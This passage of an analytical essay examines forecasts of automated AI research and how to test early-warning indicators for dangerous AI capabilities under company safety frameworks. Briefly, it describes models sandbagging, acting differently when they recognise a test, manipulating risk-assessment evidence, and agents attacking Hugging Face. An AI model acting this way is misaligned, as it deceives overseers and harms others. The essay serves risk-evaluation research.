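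The uplift rule assumes that the speed-up minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates are a speed-up of 2 today, a doubling time of five months and a 20-fold speed-up for an automated coder. The speed-up minus 1 therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The threshold for an automated coder matters less here than it does for time horizons, since raising it from 20 to 32 adds less than four months.

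The uplift rule is more sensitive to today's speed-up, which nobody has measured well. The wait is 33 months if the speed-up is now 1.2, the upper end of what a METR study found, and 13 months if it is 4, the average in an Anthropic staff survey in April 2026. METR thought its figures were too low, because people who found AI useful were less likely to take part. Lifland and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's staff overestimate the speed-up.

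The estimated doubling time has a similar weakness. It comes partly from surveys in which the speed-up rose from 1.25 to 4 within seven months, but the 1.25 is a median among heavy users and the 4 is a geometric mean. If the true starting value was 1.5, the doubling time over those months was 2.7 months, not 2. Lifland and colleagues lengthened their estimate for other reasons, which partly protects it against this error.

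For the revenue rule, the forecasters found that the leading company's revenue has grown tenfold for every 15-point rise in the ECI, Epoch AI's pooled benchmark index. The ECI rises about 15 points a year, so the fit implies that revenue grows tenfold a year. The forecasters expect a slowdown, so they use five- to sevenfold growth a year, at which a tenfold rise takes 14 to 17 months instead of 12.

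The three rules gave similar dates. Kokotajlo found this striking because he had guessed the parameters without calculating the results, and he became slightly more confident in his forecast. The agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between three independent measurements would be, because all three rules estimate how much effective compute is required and rely on the same forecast of how fast effective compute will grow. If that growth slows, all three dates move later. The same people also chose the parameters for all three rules. Lifland and colleagues admit that they may have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views, and Lifland had seen the results of the simple uplift model before he set his uplift parameters.

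To combine the rules, each forecaster gives every anchor a weight, and the model mixes the three forecasts in those proportions. Uplift gets the most weight because its end point is the clearest and its growth is the closest to exponential. If all three rules give a 50% chance by a certain date, the mixture also gives 50%, so agreement doesn't make it more certain. Averaging three independent estimates, each uncertain by 12 months, would reduce the uncertainty to 7 months. But if their errors had a correlation of 0.8, the average would still be uncertain by 11 months. A mixture is therefore a reasonable choice for estimates that share so much.

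Each forecaster then adjusts the mixture by hand. Kokotajlo moves his date a month earlier because events have followed AI 2027, the group's earlier scenario, at about 75% of its speed. Lifland moves his later to allow for mistakes in the model. Halstead lowers the probability of an automated coder by January 2030 from 70% to 60%. In April, Kokotajlo's median was mid-2028 and Lifland's was mid-2030. In the comments on the August post, a reader pointed out that Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts for a stronger kind of AI had not converged, and Lifland and colleagues agreed that this was concerning.

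Another reader reasonably objected that a speed-up, however large, does not show that a company could do without its programmers. If AI did its share of the work instantly, a 20-fold speed-up would mean that people still did 5% of the work, and the company might not be able to do without that 5%. The full model avoids this problem by assuming that the automated share eventually reaches 100%, which is the point in dispute. Evidence that an AI can finish projects without any help would address the question more directly.

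### How AI companies reach a decision

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), every new frontier model goes through automated tests with "indicative thresholds", scores that OpenAI chose in advance as signs that a model may have a dangerous capability. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, reviews the results and can conclude that the model has crossed a capability threshold, that it hasn't, or that "deep dives" are needed, such as laboratory studies with human participants. OpenAI's leadership then accepts or rejects the group's recommendation.

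No single score triggers safeguards automatically. OpenAI describes the decision as a holistic judgement on all the evidence, including how sound each test was. This lets OpenAI ignore a score inflated by a leaked answer key, but it could also ignore a score because it is inconvenient, and an outsider cannot easily tell which has happened. OpenAI wants tests with high precision and recall, meaning that most warnings are true and few dangerous models are missed. Nobody can calculate either figure without a set of models already known to be dangerous or safe.

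In August 2026 OpenAI used the framework for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that internal evaluations and expert assessments led the company to conclude that it could not rule out the highest level of cyber capability, Critical. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave two separate reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards: the evidence on Astra and the July incident in which its agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI considered a capability test and a record of behaviour together, which suits measurements that differ in kind, but it had no formula for combining them. Both came when the powerful models already existed, so they gave little lead time.

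The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July leaves even more to judgement. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It publishes a risk report every three to six months, and the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that an earlier, more mechanical version defined capability levels with required safeguards and committed Anthropic to pause if it could not put them in place in time.

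Anthropic's policy combines several conditions in its threshold for automated AI research. The threshold is met if models could replace all of the company's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically. The second condition requires both that capabilities improve at twice the rate seen without much help from AI and that automation is a plausible cause of much of the increase. The threshold therefore works like an any-signal rule, but its second condition works like an all-signals rule.

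This rule is hard to apply to the 2026 data. METR estimates that Anthropic's test scores have been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, which is just short of doubling, and the estimate's interval includes values on both sides of two. How much automation contributed is also disputed. People could use the same evidence to argue that the threshold has been met or that it hasn't.

OpenAI sets a much higher bar for the corresponding level. A model reaches Critical for self-improvement if it is a superhuman research agent, or if it cuts the time for one generation of progress to a fifth of what it took in 2024 for several months. Requiring the speed-up to last resembles the rule that a fish stock's warning had to persist for two years, which nearly halved the false alarms. But the danger grows during the months it takes to confirm a fivefold speed-up, and OpenAI calls the speed-up criterion a lagging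 indicator.

The 2025 version of Google DeepMind's safety framework used a rule closer to an ecologist's early warning. The company set an "alert threshold" on its tests at a level that suggested a model might reach a dangerous capability before the next round of testing. Crossing the threshold led to a more detailed assessment.

Lead time has been difficult for Anthropic too. Its 2023 policy included a sixfold buffer in effective compute so that a warning would come before models reached the dangerous level. In its policy history, Anthropic (2026) admits that its evaluations in one field were not designed to establish the buffer and that its techniques could not predict it confidently. The buffer would last about ten months if effective compute grew ninefold a year, the policy's example of normal progress, or about five months if progress were twice as fast.

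In February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but acknowledged that ruling this out required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model as an extra precaution.

### Key risk indicators

Risk managers in other industries use key risk indicators, measurements with a fixed level at which someone has to act. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) proposes them for AI and pairs them with key control indicators, which measure how well the safeguards work. The better a company's safeguards measured, the less strongly it would have to react to a high capability score. The framework also includes indicators from outside the company, such as the use of language models in cybercrime. These have different sources of error from a benchmark,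 but they rise only after the harm has begun.

Many companies have not set a fixed level at which an indicator counts as a warning. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a company that planned to measure its models' accuracy on public biology benchmarks but did not specify what accuracy would worry it. The company had only one indicator for each kind of risk, and scored 25% for defining its thresholds. Without a threshold, an indicator can never clearly give a warning, so an observer could not measure how often it gives false alarms.

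*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) raises a different problem, that companies use capability as a stand-in for risk without estimating how likely or severe the harm is. Even with a perfect warning that a capability has arrived, they would not know how much harm to expect from it.

No published study seems to have scored a combination of AI signals against a known jump in capability. The AI Futures Project came closest when it compared its AI 2027 scenario with later events and found that progress has been 70–90% as fast as predicted. This comparison checks the speed of progress but cannot count false alarms, and its result depends on which metrics the forecasters include. Kwa would like to test his model on data from before 2026 but thinks this is probably not feasible, because AI automated very little AI research before 2025.

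### What the microcosm had and AI lacks

The 2016 experiment was small, but Clements and Ozgul could count the correct and false warnings because they knew which tubes had collapsed, had several of each kind, kept some healthy, started from a calm period and studied organisms that did not react to the test.

In the microcosm, extinction meant two daily samples in a row without a *Didinium*. No observer can date a dangerous AI capability so precisely. One of Anthropic's thresholds is that a model could significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological weapons, and a company will not let anyone try this to find out. The best solution is to score warnings on narrower events that can be dated, such as the first released model that breaks into a particular test network in at least half of its attempts, though such an event may come long before or after the danger itself.

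The experimenters also had 26 populations that starved to death, whereas a capability such as automating all AI research will arrive for the first time only once. Testers can rerun an old AI model, while ecologists cannot rerun a dead population, but reruns only improve the estimate of what that model can do. They do not show how often warnings precede a jump between generations. Many narrow abilities have arrived one after another, however, and testers could treat each arrival like the collapse of one population. These cases are only partly independent, because a single new model often brings several abilities at once.

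Controls are harder to find because almost every measured ability of AI models has been rising, so an index that always warned would look accurate. A tester could use abilities that did not appear within a set time, such as a year, after the index was calculated. These cases resemble the hungry but viable ciliates that a better microcosm experiment would include, because general progress continues but the event does not happen. They also matter most to a company deciding whether to delay a release.

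The lack of a calm baseline is a serious problem for the 2016 formula. The ECI has risen in nearly a straight line since September 2024. The running score of a straight line levels off at about 1.7, as it does for cells that shrink steadily from the first day, so it never reaches the 2σ threshold. The index would therefore give no warning, however capable the models became. One solution is to compare each model with a fixed reference. OpenAI compares the help a model gives to novices with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as an example of a baseline for its threshold on novel weapons. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, companies choose different baselines, so their warnings are not comparable. A tester would have to choose a single baseline for all companies.

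With a fixed reference, an index that keeps rising can give only one warning, because it stays above its threshold after crossing it. A tester could detect a change of pace by applying the running score to yearly gains instead of levels, but with only a few years of data there are hardly any gains to average.

Finally, testing AI models can distort the results in ways that measuring a ciliate's size does not. Developers train models on tasks that resemble popular benchmarks, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. OpenAI lists deliberate underperformance as a research topic and suggests assuming a conservative upper bound on what the model can do. Anthropic warns that, once AI does much of the risk assessment, a model could manipulate much of the key evidence, giving all the signals the same error. Private tests, records from ordinary use and assessments by people who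 do not rely on the model would keep some of the errors independent.

### The case for one good test

Even if a tester solved these problems, a broad index might do worse than one test designed for a particular threat. Mean body size warned well of starvation because starvation affected size directly. Similarly, a test of whether a model can carry out a whole cyberattack on a defended network should warn of cyberattacks better than an average of its scores in maths, coding and law.

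Suppose the average scores of safe and dangerous models differ by two standard deviations on the cyber test, but by only 0.3 on each of three general measures. If the errors are independent and the four scores are added with equal weights, the difference in the total is 2.9/√4 = 1.45 standard deviations. If both methods wrongly flag 10% of safe models, the cyber test alone detects 76% of dangerous models and the total detects 57%. Better weights would remove the loss, but estimating them requires examples of dangerous models.

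The main argument against relying on one test is that it covers only the route to harm its designers thought of. A model might cause the same harm by deceiving employees instead of attacking software, and the test would not detect it. Single tests also become useless when models can solve all the tasks or have seen the answers. A general index is more useful for noticing that something unexpected is happening.

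A company can combine a broad test with a specific one by running a cheap, broad screen on every model and the specific test only on those the screen flags. Suppose the screen flags 95% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, the specific test flags 90% and 10%, and their errors are independent. Among 100 models, five of them dangerous, the company would run about 43 specific tests and get about four true alarms and four false ones. Running the specific test on all 100 would give four or five true alarms and nine or ten false ones, at more than twice the cost. This resembles OpenAI's automated tests and deep dives, except that OpenAI's advisers decide case by case when to look deeper. The screen must have a low threshold, because any dangerous model it misses won't get the specific test.

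### A test on past models

A fair test of a combined AI warning could start with abilities whose arrival can already be dated. Independent experts would write private tasks in several fields, such as exploiting a certain kind of software fault or finding the mistake in a laboratory protocol. They would date each ability's arrival to the release of the first model that succeeds in at least half of its attempts at the task. The testers would then run older models on the tasks to find these dates.

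Before seeing any results, the testers would publish the signals, their weights and the threshold. They could simply take the ECI, the time horizon and a test made of easier steps from the same task, standardise each against a fixed group of models, and add them with equal weights to form an index. They would calculate the index for each ability on one randomly chosen date, using only models released by then. A warning would count as correct only if the ability arrived within the next 12 months.

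The combined index would have to predict better than each of its parts and better than a simple extrapolation of the success rate on the task. Otherwise, a company could use whichever part is cheapest. Choosing the best combination after seeing the results would repeat the weakness of the 2016 study, so testers would need to try any new combination on later models.

People have become better at getting results from old models, so a model from 2024 may do much more with 2026 software than anyone could have made it do in 2024. Testing old models with today's software would make abilities seem to arrive earlier and would change the lead times. Testers could run every model with both the software of its time and current software, and use the results from the older software to judge what a warning would have achieved in practice.

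Signals such as coding uplift and the share of a company's research led by AI have too short a history for this test. Companies could start recording them now, at fixed intervals and with the same questions each time, so that testers can score them on future models. The testers should also publish each new warning before the next generation of models comes out. Testing on future models would be slow, but it would prevent anyone from adjusting the index to fit known results.

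Testers should measure lead time from a model's first internal use, where companies disclose that date. Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April, six weeks later. A warning a month before the announcement would have been too late for any danger inside the company. Testers should also report the number of missed arrivals, because an average over only the successful warnings would hide the failures.

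### How many controls are enough

Suppose the index raises no false alarms in n independent controls. If its true false alarm rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with the record at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If none of n controls produces a false alarm, the 95% upper limit on the false-alarm rate is about 3/n, where the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05 (−2.996). Ten controls without a false alarm therefore put the rate below about 30% (26% by the exact formula), and showing that it is below 10% takes about 30. Each false alarm raises the number needed.

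| False alarms observed | Controls needed to show a rate below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 29 |
| 1 | 46 |
| 2 | 61 |

Thirty controls are a minimum, because even a good index will probably raise a false alarm in at least one of them. An index with a true false-alarm rate of 5% has only a 21% chance of raising none, so the testers should plan for at least 60 controls.

The formula also assumes that the controls are independent, but abilities tested on the same few models are not. If the errors of any two controls have a correlation of just 0.1, then 30 controls provide only as much information as 30/(1 + 29 × 0.1), or about eight, independent ones. A clean record would then only show that the rate is below about a third. Adding more tasks for the same models would hardly help. The testers would need controls from different developers, fields and years, and collecting controls from different years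 takes time.

The same arithmetic applies to missed warnings. At 95% confidence, an index that gave a warning before each of four known jumps could still miss about half of future ones.
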